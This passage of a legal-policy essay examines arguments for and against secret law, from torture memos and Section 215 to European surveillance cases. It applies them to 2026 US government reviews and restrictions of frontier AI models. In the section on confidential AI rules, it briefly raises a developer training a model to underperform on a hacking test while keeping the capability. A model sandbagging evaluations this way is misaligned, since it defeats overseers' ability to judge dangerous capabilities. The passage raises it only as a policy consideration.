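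Christopher Kutz, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a reason for publicity that applies even to people who will never have to obey the rule. In *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009), Kutz takes the danger to democratic accountability as obvious, and notes that distaste for secret law goes back to Plato and was shared by undemocratic thinkers such as Bodin and Hobbes. Kutz argues that law not only guides conduct but is also how people with different values settle what they stand for as a state, or "a way of organizing the answers to the collective questions of membership". People who cannot see the law therefore cannot tell whether they agree with their own country. Kutz applies this to the secret opinions on torture. Few Americans were likely to interrogate anyone or face interrogation, but they all had a stake in whether their government allowed torture.

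Kutz's argument is stronger for some AI rules than for others. It is weak for the pass mark in a hacking test, which doesn't affect anyone's sense of citizenship. But Americans might reasonably care whether their government can choose who gets a powerful model first, or withdraw one from the public by private letter, and the argument would entitle them to know the official answer.

Goitein also cites Immanuel Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Kant's test is easier to pass than Fuller's, because a rule can be compatible with publicity even if nobody has published it. The AI framework may well pass Kant's test, since officials planned a public event to promote it and evidently did not think its principles would embarrass them.

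### The constitutional arguments

Goitein turns these ideas into arguments about the US Constitution, which has only two clauses that expressly deal with openness. One requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings, except for parts it judges to require secrecy. The other requires a regular public account of government spending. Goitein has to infer everything else from the Constitution's structure and purpose.

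Part of the case rests on self-government. People cannot ask their representatives to change a law they have never heard of, or vote anyone out over it. In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), the Supreme Court found that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend criminal trials. Under the test the court later adopted, judges ask whether the public has traditionally had access to this kind of proceeding or information, and whether access helps the process work. Goitein thinks binding law passes easily, because the country has a long tradition of publishing its laws and because publicity is central to how law functions. But lower courts have struggled to apply the test outside the courtroom. There is no tradition of public access to government reviews of unreleased software, and a judge might well ask for one.

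The separation-of-powers argument fits the AI cases better. Goitein takes it from Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor who observes that the framers of the Constitution expected Congress to work in the open and gave the president more room for secrecy. Kitrosser infers that officials may carry out a law in secret only if others can trace their actions to "publicly created and publicly known laws". Goitein adds that agencies now do much of the lawmaking that the framers expected Congress to do, so agencies should have the same duty of openness when they make law.

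The AI measures of 2026 do rather poorly by this standard. Executive Order 14409 names no statute and does not indicate that officials would withhold the framework as well as the threshold. Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited public law but did not explain how that law applied to the use of an AI model.

The most familiar objection to hidden rules is probably the lack of notice: the government should not penalise people for breaking a rule they had no way of knowing. This objection plays a smaller part in Goitein's argument, since much of the secret law in the survey binds officials, who can usually read it. Goitein argues that such secrecy still affects the public, because a limit on officials is often a right for everyone else. For example, a ruling on surveillance determines how much privacy ordinary phone users have, even though it requires nothing of them.

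The Supreme Court has not adopted any of these arguments as a general rule against secret law. Lower courts have rejected challenges to secret intelligence budgets, although the Constitution's clause on public accounts makes no exception for secrecy. Manes, who also wants secret law restricted, concludes that the courts have in effect endorsed the practice. Goitein's arguments are therefore best read as a case for what the Constitution should require, and a developer could not count on winning with them today.

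### Why secret law may be worse than secret operations

Some of these complaints apply to any government secret. The public also cannot hold officials to account for secretly breaking a published law. Goitein still thinks secret law is worse, mainly because it lasts longer and covers more. A misguided operation may be over in days, but officials can apply a misguided interpretation to case after case for years, and they are usually reluctant to overturn their own office's past advice.

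Secret interpretations are also more likely to be wrong. Since 1946, Congress has required agencies to invite public comment on most proposed rules, because it expected outsiders to notice problems that officials had missed. A few officials who write an interpretation in private get no such help, and they know that nobody can sue over an interpretation without knowing it exists. Goitein expects officials to interpret the law more loosely as a result.

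Goitein's last reason concerns programmes that seem to break a published law. Goitein quotes the law professor Peter Shane's remark that "no sane President claims to be above the law", and argues that somebody in government will usually have written an opinion explaining why such a programme is legal. If so, a duty to publish binding interpretations would also reveal many secret programmes. Defenders of secrecy could take that as a reason to oppose the duty.

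Goitein's point about durability can still hold for AI even though Commerce's restriction on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, because Commerce could lift the restriction without giving up the interpretation behind it. The point about quality is easier to see. Soon after Bloomberg published the letter, outside lawyers raised the comparison with object code, which the export rules expressly exclude. If Commerce had first proposed its interpretation in public, it would have had to answer that objection before acting.

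### The 2008 Senate hearing

Senator Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, made the political case for this view at a hearing on 30 April 2008. The Bush administration had recently released John Yoo's 2003 OLC memorandum on torture, which officials had treated as law for nine months. In the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Secret Law and the Threat to Democratic and Accountable Government* (2008), Feingold accepts secrecy for intelligence sources, military operations and nuclear programmes, but not for the law that governs the executive. He said the 81-page memo contained no operational information. J. William Leonard, who had overseen the government's classification rules, agreed that nothing in it should have been secret. In *Government in secret*, published in the Los Angeles Times, Feingold later quoted Leonard as saying that the decision to classify the memo showed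 "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" those rules.

Feingold's main complaint was practical. He argued that a general statement of the administration's policy was not enough, because Congress needed to know the legal rationale to write a statute that officials could not argue their way around. In the newspaper article, Feingold added that when the Senate approved major changes to surveillance law, almost no senators could know what the existing law was.

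Feingold also objected to OLC's position that a president could waive or modify a published executive order without telling anyone, just by not following it. The published text would stay the same and mislead anyone who read it. If OLC still holds this position, a president could, without telling AI developers, abandon the promise that the 2026 review creates no mandatory licence, because that promise appears only in an executive order.

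The witnesses disagreed about whether there was a problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of them said that "there is no such thing" as secret law. The Federation's own witness, Steven Aftergood, testified that legal requirements must be "clear and discoverable". Bradford Berenson, a lawyer, argued more carefully that OLC's opinions did not raise the due process problems of "true 'secret law'" because they did not regulate private conduct, and the officials they regulated could read them (Berenson, 2008). Most of the material was also available to Congress through its oversight work.

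Berenson's defence works poorly for AI because Commerce's letter imposed obligations on a private company. A body of unpublished export rulings on AI models would therefore come close to what Berenson called true secret law. The framework fits that description unless developers are really free to decline it.

The critics at the hearing asked for less than their language might suggest. Dawn Johnsen, a law professor who had served in an earlier administration, wanted a presumption that the government would release a limited class of OLC opinions, with operational details removed. She opposed requiring the release of all OLC opinions, and Feingold agreed. The resulting bill would have required OLC only to notify Congress when it concluded that a statute did not constrain the executive, but the full Senate never considered the bill.

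### Developers, competitors and voters

A developer that has not seen the AI framework has trouble planning a release because it may not know whether its model is covered, when to submit it or what will happen during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees would have limited access. A company that relies on its unreleased model for its own research would want to know this well before setting a launch date.

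Developers that attended the briefings can plan around such terms. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* treats the review as a compliance cost, which a company that knows what the review involves can reduce by building for it in advance. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings and have to guess. Nolan found that some of them also worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Even companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one. Others thought the exemption for open models might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

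On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to President Trump to ask him to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but argued that it had an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulators.

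There is still little evidence for the competition argument. Neither the coalition nor Nolan identified a developer that had lost a customer or misjudged a release because of the secrecy, although the framework was only weeks old and small companies may not want to complain publicly about the government. Officials could also address much of the complaint by briefing every developer that asked, without publishing anything. Publication would not help an open-source developer whose problem is that the framework leaves out its models. The competition argument therefore supports wider disclosure to the industry, but it does not show that the public needs to see the framework.

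The case for publishing the framework to everyone is that voters and Congress need to see it. The coalition pointed out that the framework gives the government early access to very powerful technology and the power to deny or restrict access for everyone else. It also wanted legislators to see the framework while they were writing their own AI rules. Feingold made much the same point about surveillance. One such legislator, Representative Lori Trahan, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led federal framework. She told Nolan that oversight belonged somewhere "it can be seen and questioned". Voters can't compare her bill with the current arrangement because only the bill is public.

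### Whether publication would make the rules clear

Publishing a law helps people plan only if its text contains what they need to know. Hafetz (2016) argues in *A Problem of Standards?* that much of what people call secret law comes from the way the government uses legal standards in national security, and that secrecy explains only part of the confusion. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A driver can apply the rule from the text alone, but whoever applies the standard later largely decides what speed is reasonable.

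Hafetz finds that national security standards tend to become vaguer and more permissive over time, whereas standards are supposed to become clearer as judges and officials decide more cases. If Hafetz is right, a person could read everything published and still not know what the government would do next.

This is a serious objection to the hope that publication would let AI developers plan. If the framework defines its key terms no better than officials reportedly did in the briefing, a small laboratory would learn little from reading it. Developers have already faced a similar problem with the letter to Anthropic. Even after Bloomberg published it, other companies could not tell from it what would make a model an unacceptable risk.

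But Hafetz's argument supports publishing decisions as well as texts. If standards become clear only through cases, developers need to see how officials decided earlier ones. A large company that submits several models a year would gradually learn what officials mean by a national-security risk, while a newcomer would have no past decisions to learn from. Publishing the decisions, with commercial details removed, would narrow that gap. It might not stop officials from stretching the standard, since Hafetz doubts that secrecy alone causes this, but outsiders could see it happen and object.

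The objection is much weaker for a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed that figure. If the government kept such a threshold secret, publishing it would remove nearly all the uncertainty, however vague other laws are.

The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 falls somewhere in between. It concerns what a model can do, which a developer can find out only by testing the finished or nearly finished model. Even if the threshold is a precise score, publishing it without the test would be of little use, because a developer could not work out how its model would score. If the director of the NSA decides which models qualify only by comparing their results with the threshold, the threshold works as a rule, and secrecy is the main reason developers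 cannot tell whether their models qualify. If the director can weigh other considerations, part of the decision rests on a standard, and developers would need to see past determinations and the reasons for them as well as the threshold.

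## The view that some legal interpretations must stay confidential

Officials who defend secret law seldom call it that. They appeal to the need to protect confidential legal advice, national security or the business secrets of the companies they deal with, which are all real interests. But keeping a rule secret needs its own justification, because a reason for hiding facts, such as the names of a company's customers, is not a reason for hiding the rule that officials apply to those facts.

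### Frank legal advice

The government's most familiar reason for confidentiality is candour. If lawyers and officials expect the public to read a legal opinion, the lawyers may leave out the doubtful parts and the officials may never ask for one. The Supreme Court accepted the general point in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), writing that people who expect their remarks to become public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It still ordered President Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

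On this view, confidentiality makes the government more law-abiding. An official who fears disclosure may act without asking for written legal advice, relying on a colleague's opinion over the phone or on no advice at all.

OLC's 2010 manual is meant to balance candour against openness. It sets a presumption that the office will publish its significant opinions fully and promptly. The office asks the requesting agency for its views, and an internal committee then decides whether to publish. OLC will withhold an opinion to protect classified information, law enforcement, internal deliberations or its confidential relationship with its government clients. The last of these grounds could cover almost any opinion, so the presumption is weaker than it sounds.

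Nineteen former OLC lawyers, including Dawn Johnsen, proposed a presumption of publication in *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (2004), which they wrote after the office's 2002 memorandum on torture leaked. They made an exception for cases where OLC advises that a proposed action would be illegal and the agency drops the idea. OLC should then ordinarily respect the agency's wish to keep the advice private, because officials might otherwise stop bringing doubtful ideas to the office.

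That concession is sensible, but it covers only advice on plans the government never carried out. Critics of secret law mostly want the opinions in which OLC approved actions the government then took. Officials have a strong reason to ask for those opinions even if OLC will publish them, because an approving opinion protects the people who rely on it. In November 2025, for example, the Washington Post reported on a classified OLC opinion about military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. The opinion concluded that personnel who took part would not be exposed to prosecution. An agency that wants that protection is unlikely to give it up for fear of publicity, though it might ask for a vaguer opinion.

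Nobody appears to have measured whether publication reduces requests. Researchers would need to know how many requests OLC receives, which it does not routinely disclose. Figures that the Project On Government Oversight collected average about 28 unclassified opinions a year on OLC's lists from 1998 to early 2017, and about 17 a year in its public database. The share of titles that OLC hid barely changed between 2012 and 2017, so the 2010 policy could hardly have been a good test of how officials react to publicity.

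A fall in the number of written opinions would be hard to interpret. In *The Law Presidents Make* (2017), the law professor Daphna Renan argues that informal advice from lawyers across the White House and the agencies has partly displaced formal OLC opinions. She connects this with the changing needs of presidents, so fear of publication is at most part of the explanation. But if that fear contributed, a duty to publish could leave the government with fewer written opinions and just as much secret law, because advice given in a meeting leaves no document to release. This version of the candour argument should worry critics most, and the available figures neither support it nor rule it out.

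OLC has recently been selective about which opinions it publishes. In June 2025 it published an opinion that a president may abolish national monuments created by earlier presidents. The government kept OLC's opinion on the boat strikes classified that year, although it let members of Congress read it. In January 2026, within two weeks of the military operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the Justice Department released a redacted version of OLC's opinion on that operation. The government evidently does not think publicity ruins legal advice when it wants the public to know its legal case. These releases do not show how many opinions OLC wrote during that time.

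### Telling adversaries where the limits are

Another common claim is that enemies can learn from published limits what the state will not do. Unlike the candour argument, it directly defends secret rules. President George W. Bush used this argument in March 2008, when he vetoed a bill that would have restricted the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army Field Manual. He objected that anyone could read the manual on the internet and that al-Qaeda had trained its members to resist the methods in it.

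The claim is plausible, since a prisoner who knows the limits of questioning has some reason to hold out. But the government later accepted this risk. President Obama applied the manual to the CIA in 2009, and in 2015 Congress put the restriction into a statute, which also requires the manual to stay public. Congress may have misjudged the danger, but it could weigh the loss of surprise against other concerns, including the country's reputation. If the limits had been secret, only the officials bound by them could have made that judgment.

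### Donesa on what Congress knew

Some defenders deny that the usual examples are secret law. Christopher Donesa argues this about Section 215, the Patriot Act provision used to collect phone records, in *Is “Secret Law” Really Either?* (2014). He is a former chief counsel of the House intelligence committee, where he worked on these powers.

Donesa first argues that Section 215 was not secret. Congress passed it in 2001 without a closed session or a classified annex, and the original text was even more permissive than the later one. From October 2001 until May 2006, the government collected the records under the president's claimed constitutional authority and the resolution that authorised force after the September 11 attacks. Only then did it move the programme to Section 215, with the FISA court's approval. Donesa therefore sees the dispute as one about interpretation and oversight. He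 suggests in a footnote that if there was a secret law, it was the resolution on the use of force, which officials have stretched to cover many things Congress never discussed.

Donesa then argues that Congress authorised the programme through the procedures it had chosen for such matters. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and the House assigned its intelligence committee to study intelligence sources and methods "on an exclusive basis". It also barred committee members from sharing classified information with colleagues except through set procedures. In December 2009 and February 2011, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees letters describing the bulk collection and asked them to make the letters available to every member of Congress. Congress then renewed Section 215. Judge Claire Eagan of the FISA court treated the renewal as approval of the programme,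 and thought it unnecessary to ask how many members had taken the chance to learn about it.

Donesa also thinks the executive would tell Congress less if every member could see everything, so denying most members access may give the committees a fuller account.

Much of this is right about the statute but misses the critics' complaint. Goitein and Manes accept that the text was public but object that its interpretation was secret. Donesa replies that courts and officials are always reinterpreting statutes, as they did with the resolution on the use of force. But when a court reinterprets a statute in public, people who dislike the result can ask Congress to change the law. Some members of Congress also said they never received the 2011 letter before they voted.

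In May 2015, after Donesa wrote, a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It also rejected the idea that Congress had approved the government's interpretation by renewing the provision, since many members and all of the public had not known about that interpretation. The ruling is consistent with Donesa's account of House procedure, but not with the conclusion he wanted to draw from it. Donesa himself had warned that the secrecy was making the programme harder to renew.

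Donesa's argument gives limited support to the AI measures of 2026. Executive Order 14409 names no statute that Congress could have approved. Two days after the framework was due, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration, asking how it would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, and whether developers could appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). One of them was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. Under the system Donesa describes, Warner should have been as likely as anyone in Congress to know the answers. Donesa's argument is stronger for the letter to Anthropic, because Congress left Commerce's deemed-export practice in place in 2018, but Commerce had not by then extended that practice to the use of an AI model.

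### MacIntosh's defence of secret rules

In *Logically Private Laws*, the Canadian philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2018) accepts that some secret rules are law and argues that they can be good law, even in a democracy. He has in mind laws that would stop working if people knew about them. Officials have to hide such a law from people who would use the knowledge to evade it, and from people who benefit from it but would lose their nerve and vote to repeal it.

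According to MacIntosh, a secret law can still be legitimate because the public chose the institutions that made it. Voters accept a constitution that gives the president power to defend the country, and they elect the president. Legislators and judges can examine the secret law, and a later president can revoke it. Nobody thinks voters must approve every court ruling or decision to prosecute, so he sees no reason they must approve every secret rule.

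Fuller would object that people need to know a law to obey it. MacIntosh replies that some laws work by telling officials what to do. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who distinguishes rules for the public from rules for judges. The public rule might be "don't steal", while another rule tells judges to be lenient with people who stole out of need. If everybody knew about the leniency, more people might steal.

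MacIntosh also suspects that critics of secret law mostly dislike what particular secret laws permit. He asks readers to imagine that President Bush had secretly banned torture. He thinks many of the same critics would have applauded and understood that the ban had to be secret to avoid emboldening the enemy. This is a fair challenge to anyone whose real objection is to torture, but it doesn't address Kutz's view that citizens have a stake in knowing what their state stands for, whether or not they would like what they learned.

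The weakest part of the case is the argument that secrecy guards against voters losing their nerve. MacIntosh compares them to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards them. He argues that after an attack people want their government to win, and would be right to stop their later, weaker selves from interfering. But Ulysses gave the order himself, and knew what the ropes were for and when they would come off. MacIntosh concedes that Americans never explicitly asked for secret laws, and says he is "not sure" whether they must have foreseen them for their consent to count. He insists that leaders must review secret laws periodically, because the reasons for them fade. But those leaders are the people who wanted the laws, or their successors, and the public cannot tell whether they have carried out the reviews.

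Part of MacIntosh's argument does not apply to technical rules. He thinks people can usually work out what a good law requires by asking what it ought to require. For example, he obeys the law on jaywalking this way, though he cannot recite it. A developer cannot use this method to work out a classified cyber threshold, or to guess that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The point about evasion applies much better to technical rules, and it is the one that defenders of a secret AI threshold need.

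### The reasons for confidential AI rules

The administration has said little about why its AI rules are confidential. The White House order classifies the benchmarking process without giving a reason. The government's fullest explanation is its October letter in the Protect Democracy lawsuit. Several reasons in the table are therefore reconstructions of what a defender could say, and are marked as such.

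| Reason for secrecy | Who has given it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Customer lists and trade secrets are confidential | The government, in its October letter | Facts |
| Officials need frank advice | The government, in its October letter | Deliberations, and the rule if officials adopt the advice |
| Detailed tests would help attackers | A trade publication | Facts about the tests |
| A threshold would show what the state can detect | Reconstructed | Partly a rule, partly facts |
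| Developers would stay just below a known threshold | Reconstructed | A rule |
| Models change faster than formal rulemaking | Reconstructed | Speed |

The commercial reason for confidentiality is the best documented, because Bot Mutiny reported that the government relied on it to withhold the names of trusted partners. A ruling on a single model might also reveal how the developer built it or when it planned to launch. Companies would probably tell the government less if their competitors could read everything they submitted. Donesa makes a similar prediction about the executive and Congress.

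All of this protects facts, but the commercial reason for confidentiality does not extend to the rules that the companies helped to shape. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly asked that developers be able to continue A/B testing, in which they compare versions of a model, without government interference during development. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the White House agreed. Such a term is not any company's trade secret and may apply to every developer in the review.

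Security concerns have already led officials to withhold facts about AI models. In June 2026, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave it. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

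In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or attack it, but still asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's published research on security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Even if the officials were right to stop the reports, that would not justify a secret rule about which models the government reviews, because the reports contained test results rather than rules.

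Cairncross has come closest to a general explanation. At the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, he said the government was "buying time for our systems to become more secure" and trying to keep the technology from adversaries, CyberScoop reported. That is a reason to delay the release of a dangerous model, but it would apply equally well if the rules for the delay were public.

The argument from speed has a similar problem. Agencies usually take months or years to write a regulation with public comment, which is too slow to keep up with new models. But an agency can skip the comment stage and still publish the rule on the day it takes effect. Congress exempted most export-control rules from the usual procedures, so Commerce could have done this in June. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a largely favourable response from a think tank,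 the researcher Theo Bearman worries that government testers may not keep up with new models and proposes giving qualified outside testers access.

A defender of confidentiality could argue that private guidance is easier to correct because no outsiders have built businesses on it. This argument has some merit while officials are still learning what their tests measure. But the companies that receive the guidance will rely on it too, and an official who can change a rule without public notice can also change it for just one company.

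The remaining reasons for confidentiality concern the threshold. Campus Technology itself argues that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could give malicious actors "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems". This is a good reason to hide the test questions, and a defender of secrecy could extend it to the threshold, because a description of what makes a model dangerous would also hint at what the NSA can measure. A foreign laboratory might then concentrate on abilities that the tests miss. The risk depends on how detailed the description is. A bare score on a secret test would reveal almost nothing, but it would also be of little use to an honest developer. A general account of the abilities that count would be more useful, and it seems unlikely to expose much that specialists could not guess.

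MacIntosh's point about evasion supports hiding the threshold from developers, who might otherwise keep a model just below it. Companies have designed around published limits before. In October 2022 the Commerce Department published performance limits for AI chips sold to China, and Nvidia soon designed a chip for Chinese customers, the A800, that stayed within them by moving data between chips more slowly. Commerce did not tighten the limits until a year later, but it did so publicly, so anyone could see what had changed.

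Evasion would matter less for the AI threshold than it did for chips. If a developer makes its model worse at hacking to avoid the review, the public is arguably safer. But the developer might instead train the model to do badly on the test while leaving the ability in place. Keeping the test questions secret would make that harder, even if the developer knew the passing score. As long as the review is voluntary, a developer can also avoid it by declining.

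The developers that agencies may share their assessments with are also the people most able to exploit the threshold. The secrecy is strictest for smaller laboratories, legislators and voters, who have no covered model to hide. Brianna Rosen welcomes classified benchmarks, but she lists the factors behind the threshold, and how fully the government will publish them, among the questions the order leaves open. If officials fear evasion, they would need to explain why they can trust the largest developers with information they withhold from everyone else.

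## The view that secrecy is acceptable under conditions

Rudesill thinks Americans can end secret law, live with it or reform it, and he proposes rules for reforming it. Manes and Goitein also propose rules for reform, though Goitein suspects that a complete ban may be better. All three would let officials hide the facts of an operation much as they do now, but would make it harder to hide a rule. According to the abstract of Rudesill's main article, posted on beSpacific, the Constitution weighs more heavily against hiding law than against hiding facts.

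Rudesill, who has worked in all three branches of government, including the intelligence agencies, wrote in Just Security that "very real national security considerations" lead officials to make secret law.

### Telling the public that a rule exists

The three scholars agree most closely that the public should be told when a secret law exists. Rudesill wants "bell ringers", public notices that the government has made a new secret law. For example, the Justice Department could post a line saying it had issued a secret opinion, and citizens could then ask Congress to look at it. Goitein would have the government keep a public index giving at least the date and general subject of every secret law. Anyone could then request a listed document under FOIA, and sue if the agency refused. Manes would forbid the government to hide the existence of a secret law.

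Notice would have added little for the Commerce letter and the AI framework, because their existence became public within days. It would matter more for a legal opinion that nobody outside the government has heard of, such as an OLC opinion on whether export law covers AI models, if one exists.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Goitein would also stop agencies from deciding alone to keep their own rules secret. When someone asks an agency to declassify a document, the agency releases at least part of it in roughly 90 percent of cases. A requester who is refused can appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments, and about 75 percent of appeals have succeeded. Steven Aftergood attributes this to the panel's members, who believe in protecting real secrets but have no interest in protecting another agency from embarrassment. Goitein would therefore require a similar panel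 to approve a secret rule at the outset. An agency could still, on its own, remove names, dates and places from a legal opinion and withhold purely administrative rules that affect nobody outside the agency.

The success rates are high, but they cover only documents that someone thought worth requesting, and a panel might be more cautious about a recent ruling. It might also be less impartial about AI, because the Pentagon has a seat on the existing panel and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, helped to write the framework.

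At present, officials may classify information if they could reasonably expect its release to damage national security. Goitein would let them keep a rule secret only if they showed that publishing it was "highly likely" to lead, directly or indirectly, to death, serious injury, or significant economic or property damage. Manes suggests borrowing the test judges use before closing a courtroom, which requires a "substantial probability" of harm to an overriding interest and allows no more secrecy than is necessary to protect that interest.

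Manes would also have the agency explain how it has addressed five features of the rule: its effect on outsiders, its novelty, the amount of detail disclosed, how long the secrecy will last, and how few people know the rule. An agency can often improve one of these with little downside, for instance by publishing a summary of a rule whose details it has to hide, as the USA FREEDOM Act requires for some FISA court rulings.

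Goitein believes a president could make most of these changes by revising the executive order on classification. A revision would be quick, but the next president could reverse it just as quickly. Manes wants Congress to write the limits into FOIA so that courts can enforce them, while admitting that this "may seem fantastical". By Manes's count, Congress had limited secret law only once in the previous fifteen years, and only because of the Snowden leaks.

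Manes therefore asks judges not to read general secrecy statutes as permission to withhold law unless Congress has clearly said that they are. If Congress then did nothing, the rule would become public. Congress could still vote for secrecy, but legislators would at least have to take that vote in public. Congress voted for secrecy after a judge ordered the release of photographs of detainee abuse, when it passed a law letting the Secretary of Defense withhold them.

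### Rules that may never be secret

Rudesill would have public statutes prevail over any secret interpretation, and would not let a secret law create a crime or expand the definition of one. Goitein proposes a broader ban, under which a secret law could not impose any duty on members of the public. Goitein would also require officials to publish pure legal analysis and any opinion that frees the executive from a statute, for example by finding the statute unconstitutional.

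Some interpretations stretch a statute while claiming to apply it, as the FISA court's reading of the word "relevant" did, and a ban on these is harder to write. Rudesill would forbid secret interpretations that are "aggressive" or surprising. Goitein agrees with the aim but expects officials to argue about what those words mean. Goitein would instead forbid a secret interpretation if most public case law is against it, or if no public case law supports it.

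For AI, that would come close to a complete ban on secret interpretations. Courts have barely begun to decide what older statutes mean for AI models, so agencies would have to publish almost every important interpretation. The June letter to Anthropic would violate the ban on two grounds, because it imposed a duty on a private company and relied on a new reading of "release". Rudesill's narrower ban might not cover the letter. Wilfully breaking export controls is a crime, so the letter arguably expanded what counts as a crime, but Commerce could reply that Anthropic had the letter and knew what it prohibited.

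Manes does not rule out secrecy for any category in advance. The letter's novelty and its effect on outsiders would both count heavily against keeping it secret, but an agency could still try to persuade a court that secrecy was necessary.

### Access for Congress and expiry

Rudesill wants Congress to see all secret law. Goitein proposes that each secret rule go immediately to the relevant committees, which would then have to make it available to every member of their chamber. The agency's inspector general would also get a copy, as would the judge in any lawsuit where the rule mattered and the government was a party.

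Under Rudesill's proposal, secret laws would expire or become public after perhaps four years. Goitein accepts the four years but doubts that a deadline is enough. The law professor Emily Berman has found that Congress usually renews expiring national security powers almost automatically, and that legislators may accept a controversial law more readily because it looks temporary. Goitein would therefore require the panel to approve each renewal unanimously and allow only two renewals, so no law could stay secret for more than 12 years. Goitein concedes the number is somewhat arbitrary, but other classified documents can wait 25 years for a mandatory review.

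Even if a secret ruling expired after four years, the model it concerned would probably be obsolete by then, and a competitor that had guessed wrongly about the rule might have gone out of business. Manes mentions a version that would suit AI better, in which agencies publish each secret law within twelve months unless Congress votes to keep it secret, but he worries about the burden on Congress.

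### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain but not the United States, allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights takes this to mean that people must be able to find the law and foresee how it will work. The court is less strict about foreseeability in surveillance cases. A suspect need not be able to predict a wiretap, but the public must be able to tell in what circumstances the state may use one.

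The campaign group Liberty won a case in 2008 because Britain had published nothing about how officials chose which intercepted communications to examine, or how they shared, stored and destroyed them. By then the government had published a code of practice under a newer statute, and the court thought this suggested that it could have published such rules earlier without harming national security.

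After the Snowden leaks, Liberty and other groups challenged GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. Part of the case concerned GCHQ's detailed internal rules for handling communications that the NSA had intercepted and passed to it. In December 2014 the tribunal held that these rules could remain unpublished if the public knew they existed, their content was "sufficiently signposted", and they were subject to proper oversight.

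The government had released a short summary of the arrangements during the case, after a closed hearing. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the system had been unlawful before that disclosure and was lawful afterwards. The British test therefore requires more than Rudesill's notice, since people must have some idea of what the rule contains, but it sets no expiry date.

The Strasbourg court considered British surveillance again in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021). It upheld the rules for receiving intelligence from foreign agencies, which gives the tribunal's approach some support, although by then those rules were in a public code of practice. The court also found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to private life, largely because of two faults that publishing the rules would not have cured. Nobody independent of the government authorised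 the warrants, and controls on search terms were inadequate.

The American AI framework would probably fail the signposting test. People know it exists, but the executive order does not mention the reported exemption for open models, so it is a poor guide to what the framework contains. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and which companies have access to it as unknown. Even in Europe, the test would apply only if a developer first showed that the state had interfered with one of its rights under the Convention.

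### Proposals for AI restrictions

Adam Conner makes a similar argument about AI in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he warns that officials could also use this power for political favours, such as secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. He therefore argues that Congress should require disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". Anthropic has also called for a transparent process set out in statute.

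The words about authority matter because the government can restrict a model without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Conner cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's statement confirms much of what Protect Democracy could only allege about a private agreement. A law that covered only formal orders would not have required the government to disclose its request.

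An override would be hard to design. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto, and presidents seldom sign laws that reverse their own orders. Congress could instead make restrictions lapse unless it voted to extend them.

Two U.S. House bills deal with restrictions on models, though neither includes an override. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

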